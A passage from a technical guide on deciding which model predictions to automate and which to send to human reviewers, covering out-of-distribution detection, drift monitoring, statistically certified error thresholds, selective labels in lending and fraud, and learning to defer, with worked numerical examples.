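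Published results can also be too optimistic because researchers often tune and test a detector on the same kind of unusual case. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little tuned detectors on one set of unfamiliar images and tested them on another in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2019). Accuracy was well below what the usual tests had suggested, and many methods were little better than guessing on large, realistic images. Detectors for tabular data probably have the same problem, although the accuracy figures may differ. For example, a bank that tunes its detector on typing errors may find that it misses a new type of fraud.

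*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) offers a replacement for the standard benchmark for detecting unusual cases in tables, which has only 57 datasets. The new benchmark has 790 datasets with anomalies that are meaningful in the real world, 856 with statistical outliers and 800 artificial ones. Separating meaningful anomalies from statistical outliers is useful for a firm that pays for reviews, because a rare case is not necessarily one that the model gets wrong.

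### Weighing likely errors and unfamiliarity together

Franc and colleagues extend Chow's rule to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. Let $\pi$ be the share of unfamiliar cases, and let $p_I(x)$ and $p_O(x)$ describe how common cases like $x$ are among familiar and unfamiliar cases, respectively. The ratio $g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x)$ measures how unfamiliar the case looks.

Suppose letting the model decide has an expected loss of $r(x)$ if the case is familiar and $\varepsilon_2$ if it is not, while a review costs $\varepsilon_1$ for a familiar case and $\varepsilon_3$ for an unfamiliar one. Review is cheaper when

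$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_2 \;>\; (1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,\varepsilon_1 + \pi\,p_O(x)\,\varepsilon_3.$$

Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) \;>\; \varepsilon_1.$$

The best rule therefore adds a multiple of the unfamiliarity to the expected loss. If there are no unfamiliar cases, $\pi$ is zero and the rule is the same as Chow's.

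Suppose 1% of a lender's applicants are unfamiliar, every review costs €5, and deciding an unfamiliar case automatically loses €105 on average. The multiplier is $100 \times 0.01/0.99$, or about 1.01, so the lender should review an application when $r + 1.01g$ is above 5:

| Applicant | Expected loss $r$ (€) | Unfamiliarity $g$ | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 4.10 | Model decides |
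| B | 6 | 0.1 | 6.10 | Review |
| C | 1 | 10 | 11.10 | Review |
| D | 4 | 2 | 6.02 | Review |

A single score cannot reproduce these decisions. Any cut-off on expected loss that sends C to a reviewer would also send A, whose expected loss is higher, and a cut-off on unfamiliarity would treat A and B alike. Using two separate tests would still miss D, whose expected loss is below €5 and whose unfamiliarity is too low to justify a review by itself. D is about 98% likely to be an ordinary applicant, but the small chance of a €105 loss is enough to make a review worthwhile.

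In practice, nobody knows $p_O$, because the lender has no sample of the unusual applicants it will meet next year. Franc and colleagues establish the best rule when both distributions are known, but they don't show how to learn the distributions. A lender could assume that unfamiliar cases are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Then $g$ is high wherever the training data are sparse, and distance detectors roughly measure that sparsity.

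Franc and colleagues checked the rule on artificial data with known distributions. Each method had to accept at least 70% of familiar cases and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. Ranking by expected error alone could not meet both limits. Ranking by unfamiliarity alone, the best possible detector of unfamiliar cases, had the highest error rate of the methods that met them, at 15.7% of the familiar cases it accepted. The best weighting of both scores had an error rate of 13.3%.

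On real images the gain was much smaller. When the classifier was trained on a standard set of small photographs and the unfamiliar images came from a similar set, the error rate among accepted images was 0.676% with the classifier's confidence, 0.665% with nearest neighbours and 0.652% with both. Using both avoided about one error per 8,000 accepted images compared with nearest neighbours alone. The combination did not perform best on every measure, although the paper says it did. When the classifier was trained on handwritten digits and the unfamiliar images showed clothing, an existing method detected the clothing better than either combination. The case for using two scores is therefore mainly mathematical, and a firm would have to measure the benefit on its own data.

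### A test on disease risk

Tosaki and colleagues compared disagreement among neural networks with other ways of setting aside people unlike those in the training data. They calculated risk scores with boosted trees that predict whether a person will develop diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats within a year. They trained the trees on health checks from the Japanese city of Hirosaki and applied them in Wakayama, where people were on average ten years older. The AUROC was lower in Wakayama by 0.11 for diabetes, 0.09 for blood fats and 0.02 for blood pressure.

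They then ranked the people in Wakayama with five detectors, also trained on Hirosaki data. One was an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The other four used neural networks that predict the same diseases: the energy score, a measure related to the Mahalanobis distance and calculated from a network's internal activations, and two measures of disagreement among five networks.

Reconstruction error gave the best results overall. Setting aside the 31.1% of people with the highest error raised the AUROC for diabetes from 0.80 to 0.90, and setting aside 34% raised it for blood fats from 0.70 to 0.76. It made no real difference for blood pressure. The energy score did not improve the AUROC for any disease. When Tosaki and colleagues repeated the test within Hirosaki, where the population had not changed, the best detector for each disease raised the AUROC by only 0.015 to 0.021 while setting aside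 between 24% and 38% of people.

Only 12 of the 312 people in the diabetes test set developed the disease, so the AUROC of 0.80 could be off by about 0.15 either way. The 31.1% figure also comes from the point where the curve peaked on the test data. A clinic would have to choose its cut-off beforehand, so it would probably gain less.

The improvement may also come partly from removing the hardest cases. Among people who developed diabetes, those set aside had lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, than those the model kept. HbA1c was the model's most important input, so the model would probably have underestimated the risk for many of the people set aside. Removing them raises the AUROC for everyone else, but the clinic still has to decide how to handle the removed cases. A doctor reviewing their records would see the same reassuring HbA1c, and the study did not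 test whether doctors would predict any better.

### Harmless oddities

Most unusual cases are harmless. A detector may flag a customer who goes on holiday, buys a wedding dress or sells a house. Suppose 20 of a firm's 10,000 daily payments are unfamiliar in a way that misleads the risk model. A detector that catches 16 of them and flags 2% of the other payments produces about 216 flags a day, of which only 7% are useful. At €5 a review, the firm pays about €67 for each useful flag.

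New customers and merchants are an especially common source of false alarms. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied detectors that have to accept ordinary cases from a new source, such as a new seller on a marketplace, but flag cases of a kind missing from the training data. With the training data held fixed, 13 of 14 detectors rated ordinary cases from new sources as stranger than ordinary cases from familiar ones. In a data set of hand gestures, a model's typical confidence was 0.98 for known gestures by familiar people, 0.51 for known gestures by new people, and 0.76 for a gesture missing from its training data. A reviewer who started with the least confident cases would therefore have seen mostly ordinary gestures by new people.

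Ordinary tests hide this problem because they split the data at random, so every seller or customer in the test set also appears in the training set. On six tasks, random splitting raised the AUROC of eight detectors by 5 to 16 points on a 100-point scale and changed which detector ranked first.

Wu and colleagues propose holding out some known sources, treating them as new and recording how unusual their ordinary cases look. A payment company with 500 merchants could remove 100 of them from the reference data, score their past payments against those of the other 400, and repeat this until every merchant has been held out once. If 1% of ordinary payments at familiar merchants score above the cut-off but 12% of those at held-out merchants do, the company can expect to flag about 12% of ordinary payments at new merchants. It can then raise the cut-off for new merchants until only 1% of the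 held-out payments exceed it.

The full method combines three distances with the model's confidence, all measured against these held-out cases. It had an average AUROC of 0.818 on 14 tables where every test case came from a new source. Simpler detectors scored 0.742 (nearest neighbours), 0.712 (Mahalanobis distance), 0.705 (isolation forest) and 0.566 (the model's confidence). Wu and colleagues built both the method and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. A firm can use the held-out comparison with any detector.

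A firm can also avoid some false alarms by giving the detector only the features that affect the risk score. Tosaki and colleagues trained their detectors on 334 items, although each disease model used only 20. Their detector could therefore set someone aside because of unusual sleeping habits that did not affect the score. But a detector that ignores some features can miss new kinds of cases. One of the distances that Wu and colleagues use considers only directions that separate the known classes, so it is less sensitive to newcomers and cannot detect a new kind of case that differs only in other ways. They therefore also use a distance based on all the features.

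### Fraudsters who imitate customers

Detecting unusual cases catches fraud only when the fraud looks unusual, and fraudsters have an incentive to make it look normal. Suppose a cardholder usually spends between €20 and €80 at one supermarket. A thief who knows this can use the card to buy a €60 gift voucher there. The payment is close to the average of the cardholder's past payments, so its Mahalanobis distance is near zero and it looks more typical than most genuine payments. A cut-off low enough to flag the thief would also flag thousands of genuine customers.

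The tests described above provide little evidence about such opponents, because they used patient data and photographs, in which no one was trying to imitate the training data. Shafaei and colleagues explicitly exclude images altered to fool a model and treat them as a separate problem.

Imitation is harder when the detector checks combinations of features. A thief may choose a typical amount and time of day, but the cardholder may make purchases of that size only at weekends. The payment is then ordinary in each feature but unusual in the combination, like the applicant at (2, −2). Information that the thief cannot easily copy, such as the device the cardholder normally uses, also makes imitation harder.

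A firm can also examine a card's recent transactions together instead of one at a time. One €60 voucher is normal, but 15 in a day are unusual, so the features should include totals and counts over the past hour, day and week. A thief can respond by buying one voucher a day, but this slows the fraud and gives the cardholder more time to notice it. The detector therefore limits the losses even if it never flags a payment.

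The risk model should detect frauds that imitate genuine payments in known ways. Once reviewers and cardholders have reported enough voucher frauds, the model can learn that vouchers are risky even when everything else about the payment is normal. Unreported frauds stay in the training data as genuine payments, so later frauds of the same kind look familiar and are harder to detect.

### When the whole population changes

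The detectors described so far judge one case at a time. They can miss a change in the population (drift) because each new case may be ordinary. For example, if the share of a lender's applicants who are under 35 rises from 50% to 70%, no single young applicant is unusual.

Lenders often measure such changes with the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands, by age or by risk score for instance, and compare each band's share $e_i$ in the training data with its recent share $a_i$:

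$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

When the shares move from 50/50 to 70/30, the index is

$$0.2 \times \ln 1.4 + (-0.2) \times \ln 0.6 \approx 0.067 + 0.102 \approx 0.17.$$

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable and a value above 0.25 means a major change, so 0.17 should be investigated further. These thresholds are not adjusted for the number of applicants. With ten bands and only 90 recent applicants, the index averages about 0.1 from chance alone. It also becomes infinite if a band is empty, so lenders merge small bands.

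The index cannot detect single unusual cases, just as the detectors cannot detect drift. One applicant with an income in forints among 10,000 changes a band's share by at most 0.01 percentage points, which has no visible effect on the index. The index is also calculated for each feature separately, so it misses changes in how features combine. If income and spending keep their old distributions but high earners start to report low spending, both indices stay at zero while the Mahalanobis detector flags many applicants.

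A sudden rise in flags is a useful sign of drift. Suppose a detector normally flags 1% of 10,000 applicants and one morning flags 8%. Someone should first look at a few of the 800 flagged cases for a common cause. If the cause is a new web form that asks for monthly instead of annual income, correcting the data is a better response than sending all 800 applicants to reviewers. If the scores are affected, automatic approvals should stop until the data is corrected.

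Inputs can drift without making the scores wrong. Suppose applicants under 35 default 6% of the time and older applicants 2%, and the model predicts these rates correctly. If the share of younger applicants rises from 50% to 70%, the overall default rate rises from 4% to 4.8%, but each score is still right. The lender will need more money to cover losses, but it will not need a new model.

The opposite case is more dangerous. If the age mix stays the same but the default rate among young applicants doubles to 12%, the index stays at zero while every young applicant's score is half what it should be. Statisticians call this concept drift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found that concept drift substantially reduced the accuracy of TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. According to the paper, the model is a better choice when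 only the mix of inputs changes.

The lender can detect concept drift only by comparing its scores with actual outcomes, because the inputs have not changed. For a loan, these outcomes may take a year or more to arrive. Until then, any limit on the error rate that the lender calculated from older cases may no longer hold.

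## Setting a threshold that limits errors, and checking it

A firm can limit the error rate by using a calibration sample, a set of cases with known answers that the model was not trained on. The firm finds a threshold above which errors in the sample are rare enough, then calculates how likely it is that the sample has so few errors only by luck.

### From a count of errors to a bound

Suppose the firm wants at most 1% of the invoice fields it accepts automatically to be wrong. At €40 each, errors would then cost at most €0.40 per accepted field on average, less than the €0.60 cost of a review. The firm has people read a random sample of fields from the images. In this sample, 1,000 fields score above the proposed threshold, and six of them are wrong.

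The observed error rate is 0.6%, but the true rate could still be above 1%. If it were exactly 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain six or fewer errors about 13% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and a firm that wants 95% confidence needs it to be at most 5%. With three errors instead of six, the p-value would be about 1%, and the threshold would pass.

The same test can be written as an upper bound on the error rate. For $k$ errors among $n$ accepted fields, the 95% upper bound $U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

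$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

The firm can certify a limit of 1% if it finds no more than four errors among 1,000 fields. Three errors give a bound of about 0.8%, while six give about 1.2%, which exceeds the limit.

### Learn-Then-Test

A firm usually considers several thresholds. If it tests 20 and keeps any that pass, there are 20 chances for a bad one to pass by luck. Suppose all 20 have true error rates just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one threshold would pass about 64% of the time. The tests are not independent, because a field that passes a strict threshold also passes every looser one, but the chance of accepting a bad threshold is still higher than 5%.

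Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general way to deal with this. The firm lists its candidate thresholds and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit. It then corrects for the number of tests, so that the chance of certifying even one bad threshold stays below a chosen level $\delta$, here 5%. This table shows a calibration sample of 4,000 fields and a limit of 1%:

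| Threshold | Fields accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,200 | 3 | 0.25% | 0.002 |
| 0.98 | 1,800 | 8 | 0.44% | 0.007 |
| 0.97 | 2,300 | 13 | 0.57% | 0.017 |
| 0.95 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.74% | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 3,100 | 34 | 1.10% | 0.74 |

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five thresholds, each p-value must be at most 0.01, so only 0.99 and 0.98 pass. Fixed-sequence testing is less strict and allows each test the full 5%. The firm chooses the order of the tests before it looks at the data, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and stops at the first failure. The firm can now certify 0.97 as well, which raises coverage from 45% to 57.5%. The 5% doesn't need to be divided because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one it tests, and the chance of that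 is at most 5%.

The order of the thresholds matters. If the list had started at 0.999, where perhaps 200 fields pass without an error, the p-value would have been 0.13 ($0.99^{200}$) and the procedure would have stopped without certifying any threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that divides the 5% among several starting points.

The threshold of 0.95 fails even though its observed error rate is 0.74%. A firm that took the loosest threshold with an observed rate below 1% would choose it, but if the true rate at that threshold were 1.2%, about one sample in five would still have an observed rate of 1% or less.

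The method can also set a confidence threshold and a threshold for unfamiliar cases together. In a test on small photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a detector to set aside at most 5% of familiar images. For the rest, the model listed possible labels, and the list could omit the true one at most 1% of the time. The detector still set aside more than 99% of images from another data set. The researchers had accepted a 10% risk that the chosen thresholds would break either limit, and this happened in about 10% of repeated random splits of the data.

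### What the guarantee covers

Learn-Then-Test guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified threshold has a true error rate within the limit, so the firm may pick the cheapest one without a further correction. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are uncalibrated or rank fields poorly. However, if they rank fields poorly, the firm will certify a threshold with very low coverage or no threshold at all, as Jin and colleagues found with the models' own stated confidence.

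The 5% risk means that about one calibration sample in 20 could lead the firm to certify a threshold that breaks the limit, and the firm couldn't tell from that sample. Lonkar therefore recommends evaluating the chosen threshold once on separate data, and not relaxing it after seeing the errors there.

The limit also applies to the long-run average. If the firm accepts 5,000 fields a day and 1% are wrong, it can expect 50 errors on a typical day, and 60 would be unremarkable. The limit covers accepted fields as a group, and a field that only just passes the threshold is usually more likely to be wrong than the average one.

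If each invoice has 12 fields and errors are independent, a 1% error rate per field leaves at least one error in about 11% of invoices ($1 - 0.99^{12}$). Keeping that share to 1% would require an error rate per field of about 0.08%, and certifying that rate would take about 3,600 accepted calibration fields with no errors. The true share of faulty invoices is probably lower than 11%, because errors cluster on bad scans. The firm can avoid converting between field and invoice error rates by calibrating on whole invoices and counting an invoice as wrong if any field is wrong.

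### Limiting the average loss

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler procedure with a weaker guarantee. It works for any loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, such as the share of all fields that are both accepted and wrong. The paper proves that the procedure can fail almost completely for losses that can rise, which include selective risk.

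The procedure picks the loosest threshold $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Here $n$ is the size of the calibration sample, $\hat{R}_n$ the average loss in that sample, $B$ the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ the limit. If a wrongly accepted field has a loss of 1 and every other field a loss of 0, the left side becomes $(k+1)/(n+1)$, where $k$ is the number of wrongly accepted fields. The procedure therefore adds one imaginary error. In the sample of 4,000 fields, a limit of 0.5% of all fields allows 19 errors, so the threshold of 0.97 passes with 13 errors and 0.95 fails with 20.

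This guarantee holds on average over many calibration samples, so the threshold from any one sample may well break the limit. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels the software missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, partly because of chance differences between the test images. A firm that has promised a customer or an auditor a fixed limit should use Learn-Then-Test.

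### When new cases differ from the sample

Both procedures assume that the calibration cases and the new ones come from the same population, which fails if the calibration documents are easier than the new ones. Suppose that, above a given threshold, the error rate is 0.3% for fields from digital PDFs and 3% for fields from scans. If scans supply 10% of the accepted fields in the calibration sample, the overall error rate is 0.57%. If they supply 40% in daily use, the rate is 1.38%, which breaks the firm's 1% limit even though the software works as before.

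When the firm knows how the mix differs, it can reweight the sample. Giving each field from a scan a weight of 4 and each field from a PDF a weight of 2/3 restores the 60/40 mix. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. By the formula used earlier for effective neighbours, 1,000 reweighted fields give about the same precision as 500 unweighted ones.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested such remedies on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. When the share of requests outside the model's known topics rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers accepted under the old threshold were right. Reweighting with the exact shares brought accuracy back to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. With estimated shares, which are all a firm would normally have, coverage was higher and accuracy lower than with the exact shares.

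Reweighting cannot correct concept drift, because the inputs stay the same, so the firm needs new labels. In *Available Guardrails*, new labels after a 5% shift of this kind raised accuracy to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. After a 10% shift, recalibration left no requests for the model to answer. Monitoring was also slow, with 2,000 checks detecting a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time. These figures come from short requests, and the loss of coverage on documents could be quite different.

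Even when the population is stable, the cases in the sample may not be independent. Lonkar warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials. Suppose 1,000 calibration fields from 100 templates contain no errors, and the software reads each template either always correctly or always wrongly. The firm has only 100 independent results, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3% instead of 0.3%.

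### A bad field type behind a good average

Suppose the firm accepts 10,000 fields. Of these, 9,600 are names, dates and amounts, of which 48 (0.5%) are wrong. The other 400 are bank account numbers, of which 40 (10%) are wrong. The total is 88 errors, or 0.88%, within the limit of 1%. But at the costs used earlier, the 48 errors in names, dates and amounts cost €1,920, and the 40 wrong account numbers cost €80,000.

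*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that a firm cannot detect or correct this with an average limit. Lonkar proposes setting a separate limit for each kind of critical field and automating only if every kind meets its limit, however good the average is.

The firm can also choose a separate threshold for each field type. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves that conformal risk control then keeps its guarantee within every group, provided no case belongs to two groups. Each threshold depends only on that group's calibration cases, so a large number of easy dates cannot offset misread account numbers.

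The drawback is the amount of labelling. To certify a 1% limit for one field type, the firm needs at least 299 accepted calibration fields of that type, all of them correct. With 19 field types, as in Jin and colleagues' real invoices, a joint 95% guarantee under Bonferroni's correction needs 592 fields of each type, or more than 11,000 in total. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) uses Holm's correction, which is somewhat less demanding because it divides the 5% significance level by 19 only for the smallest p-value, then by 18 for the next, and so on until a test fails.

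The firm may never collect enough labels for rare fields. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with laser sensors, notes that guarantees for small groups become uninformative. The firm can merge similar field types, though this may hide a type with a high error rate, or send the rare fields to reviewers.

### Outcomes nobody sees

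Calibration needs true answers for the cases that a threshold would accept. For invoices, the firm can get these by having someone check the invoices themselves. Records of past reviews are not enough, because reviewers normally see only fields below the current threshold. Complaints also miss some errors. A supplier who is paid €34 instead of €84 will probably complain, but one who is overpaid may not. Other errors surface only when someone audits the accounts, and a wrong item description may never be noticed.

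Selective labels do the most harm in lending, where no document shows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender that refuses everyone above a 10% risk of default has no recent outcomes for applicants at 12%. It can use the loans it has made to calibrate a stricter cut-off, but not to determine whether a looser one would be profitable.

Blocked payments leave the same gap, but Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that the remaining data are still somewhat useful. Suppose two models each block 100 payments out of 10,000, and the frauds among the rest are eventually discovered. If the first model let through 12 frauds and the second 8, the second is better, even though nobody knows how many of the blocked payments were genuine. The firm would have to run each model on similar traffic, because a new model might approve payments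 that the old one had blocked.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's error rate when a firm faces both selective labels and a changed population. On intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that correct for only one of the two problems. The method assumes that the recorded features explain which outcomes are missing. The unrecorded court judgments in the earlier example would break this assumption.

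### A lender that approved loans at random

Kozodoi and colleagues got their randomly approved loans from Monedo, an online lender. Their data covered 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain, with 2,409 features each. Monedo had accepted 39,579 in the usual way, rejected 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random. Bad loans, meaning those with at least three months of missed payments, made up 39% of the loans accepted in the usual way and 66% of those approved at random.

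Their method for evaluating a model includes rejected applicants as well as accepted ones. It assigns each rejected applicant a random outcome, using the probability from an earlier risk score, so an applicant with a 70% risk counts as a bad loan in about 70% of the draws. It then calculates the model's performance on both groups together, repeating the draws until the average result is stable.

When the model was evaluated on accepted applicants alone, the estimate of its AUROC on the random loans was off by about 0.12. Including the rejected applicants reduced that error to 0.01. It also reduced the error in the estimated rate of bad loans among applicants the model would approve, from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Selective labels affect the earlier risk scores too, but simulations suggested that using even quite poor scores is better than leaving the rejected applicants out.

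A second method adds some rejected applicants to the training data. An isolation forest first removes the rejected applicants least like the accepted ones, because their outcomes would be hard to guess, and those most like the accepted ones, because they would add little. Logistic regression then labels the applicants with the most extreme scores as good or bad, and boosted trees are trained on the enlarged data. This repeats until the corrected evaluation stops improving. The AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.817, and the share of bad loans among approved applicants fell from 23.9% to 22.1%. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad lowered the AUROC to 0.668.

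The reported profit gain of about 8% from better evaluation is doubtful. Kozodoi and colleagues calculate a gain of $29.27 on an average loan of $375, which is 7.8% of the amount lent, not of the profit. They also say the gain never exceeds 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on the same loan. The improvement in evaluation does not depend on these figures.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct check on automatic decisions is to have people examine a random sample of them. If $n$ independent cases contain no errors, Lonkar gives the 95% upper bound as

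$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is roughly $3/n$. With 600 clean cases, the bound is just under 0.5%. To get it below 0.1%, the firm would need 2,995.

Checking 600 accepted invoice fields costs €360 at €0.60 each. According to Jin and colleagues, financial institutions have to check samples of processed documents anyway, including automatically approved ones, and can use the results to recalibrate. The sample has to come from all automatic decisions, because the formula doesn't apply if reviewers choose the fields that look suspicious.

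A good system can easily fail this audit. If its true error rate is 0.2%, a sample of 600 will contain no errors only about 30% of the time. One error raises the bound to about 0.8%, and the firm cannot keep adding cases until the result looks good, because each new check is another chance to pass by luck. It should plan a larger audit from the start. If it checks 3,000 fields and finds at most eight errors, it can still certify an error rate below 0.5%. The same system would pass this larger audit about 85% of the time, and the audit would cost €1,800.

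The audit may also miss some errors. If the checkers miss a fifth of the errors, a bound of 0.5% on the errors they find becomes a bound of about 0.62% on all errors. The firm can reduce this risk by having the checkers read each value from the image before they see the software's answer.

### What an audit costs for loans and payments

Auditing approved loans costs little, since the lender only has to wait for the outcomes. It can audit refusals only by lending to people it would have turned away. Suppose a repaid loan earns €100 and a default loses €900, as before, and the refused applicants have a 30% risk of default. Each loan then loses €200 on average, so 600 of them cost €120,000. The lender learns this group's default rate to within about 3.7 percentage points, but perhaps only after a year or more. Some borrowers also end up with a default on their record because of a loan the lender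 expected to lose money on.

Monedo's random loans give a rough idea of the cost. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a loss of half the amount owed when a borrower defaults. A repaid loan earns $65 and a defaulted loan loses $155. If 66% default, the average loss is about $80 per loan, or about $158,000 for all 1,967. Monedo would have approved some of these applicants anyway, so the extra cost of the experiment was lower.

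For payments, the cost depends strongly on the score. If a missed fraud costs €500 and blocking a legitimate customer costs €25, approving a payment with a 50% probability of fraud costs €237.50 more on average than blocking it, or €142,500 for 600 such payments. At a probability of 5%, just above the point where blocking becomes cheaper, the difference is only €1.25 per payment, or €750 for 600.

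A firm can therefore let through a larger share of the payments near the cut-off and very few of the riskiest. If it approves one in 10 of the first group and one in 1,000 of the second, it must weight each outcome to count for 10 payments in the first group and 1,000 in the second. The estimate for the riskiest payments will be imprecise, since one extra fraud changes it by 1,000 payments. But the firm mostly needs to know whether its cut-off is in the right place, and it can learn this from the payments near the cut-off, which cost less to let through.

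## Choosing which reviewer gets which case

The rules so far select cases for review based on how low the model's confidence is or how much the case differs from the training data, and they mostly ignore differences between reviewers. But a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the reviewer who receives it.

Suppose a firm's staff can review 100 payments a day, and the model has low confidence in two groups of 100. It classifies 60% of the payments from a newly opened market correctly, and 80% of the large purchases by long-standing customers. If the firm sends reviewers the cases with the lowest model confidence, they get the payments from the new market. The reviewers are unfamiliar with that market and also get 60% right, so the firm pays for 100 reviews without reducing its errors. Reviewing the large purchases instead would prevent 15 errors, because reviewers could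 phone the customers and get 95% right.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma-detection model that is poor at recognising unpigmented melanoma, where the doctor who would take over is even worse at it. The model should then decide the case despite its low confidence. The paper uses the term "learning to defer" for training a system to account for the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses when it hands over cases.

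### The rule for deferring

If all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the best rule is simple. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the system should defer case $x$ when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \;\le\; P(\text{reviewer right} \mid x).$$

The left side is the probability that the model's best guess is right. With several reviewers, the case goes to the one most likely to be right, unless the model is more likely to be right than any of them.

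The earlier rule for invoice fields, $q < 1 - r - c/L$, used the same reviewer error rate $r$ for every field. Learning to defer lets $r$ vary by case and reviewer. If $r$ is constant, the rule reduces to Chow's.

The right side is harder to estimate than the left. A reviewer may have information that the model lacks, such as the customer's answer on the phone, and the system has to predict how useful that information will be before anyone has phoned the customer. The reviewer may also be biased. Madras and colleagues point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should probably defer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

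### Training the model and the router together

Madras and colleagues train two outputs at once, a prediction and a decision $s_i$ on whether to pass case $i$ to the reviewer. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \Bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i, \hat y_i^{\text{model}}) + s_i\,\ell(y_i, \hat y_i^{\text{reviewer}}) + s_i\gamma\Bigr],$$

where $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the true answer $y_i$, and $\gamma$ is a fixed charge for each review. The reviewer's past decisions enter as data that training cannot change. If the reviewer was usually wrong on a certain kind of case, passing such cases increases the sum, so training makes the system pass fewer of them.

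Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. A fraud model then has three outputs, for "genuine", "fraudulent" and "defer", which add up to 1. For a past payment whose true class is $y$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[\text{reviewer right}]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

The indicator equals 1 if the reviewer decided that payment correctly and 0 otherwise, so a high deferral output lowers the loss only where the reviewer was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the outputs with the lowest average loss follow the rule above. Suppose a payment has a 70% chance of being genuine and the reviewer has an 80% chance of deciding it correctly. The ideal outputs are 0.7/1.8, 0.3/1.8 and 0.8/1.8, or about 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, and the system defers. If the reviewer were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be about 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would decide.

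These outputs are less reliable as estimates of a reviewer's accuracy. In the example, the 80% can be recovered by calculating 0.444/(1 − 0.444). But nothing keeps the deferral output below 0.5, and by the same formula an output of 0.6 would imply that the reviewer is right 150% of the time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) cites later research that traced poor calibration to this loss.

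The argument for training the classifier and the router together is that a simple classifier can then specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and the classifier can only separate the classes with a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to everyone and probably fits neither group. When the two are trained together, the router can send the larger group to the expert and the classifier can fit the smaller one well.

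Leitão and colleagues object that a specialised classifier is useless on the cases it normally defers, so a firm cannot show reviewers its scores on those cases as advice. If reviewers are off sick, the classifier also has to decide cases it never learned to handle. For a fraud team with changing shifts, this seems a strong reason to train the classifier on all cases.

### A fraud classifier, a model of the reviewers and a solver

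Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, train the parts separately. Their method, DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework), divides a batch of alerts, such as a day's worth, between a classifier and a team of reviewers. The alerts come from a model that has already screened all cases and flagged the suspicious ones.

The classifier estimates the probability of fraud for each alert. A second model, the human expertise model, uses an alert's features and a reviewer's identity to estimate the probability that the reviewer would decide the alert correctly. It learns from past alerts for which the firm knows both whether there was fraud and what one reviewer decided. One model covers the whole team, so if all the reviewers tend to refuse genuine applicants of a certain kind, it can learn this from their combined decisions.

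A solver then chooses the assignments. Let $A_{i,a}$ be 1 if alert $i$ goes to decision-maker $a$ and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises

$$\sum_i \sum_a \hat P(\text{correct} \mid x_i, a)\,A_{i,a}$$

subject to two conditions, that each alert goes to exactly one decision-maker and that nobody gets more alerts than they can handle in that batch. The formula printed in the paper asks for the minimum of this sum. That must be a misprint, since the text describes maximising it. The limits enter only at this stage, so a firm can change them every morning without retraining anything.

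Suppose three alerts arrive, each of two reviewers has time for one, and the classifier decides the remaining one. These are the estimated probabilities of a correct decision:

| Alert | Classifier | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
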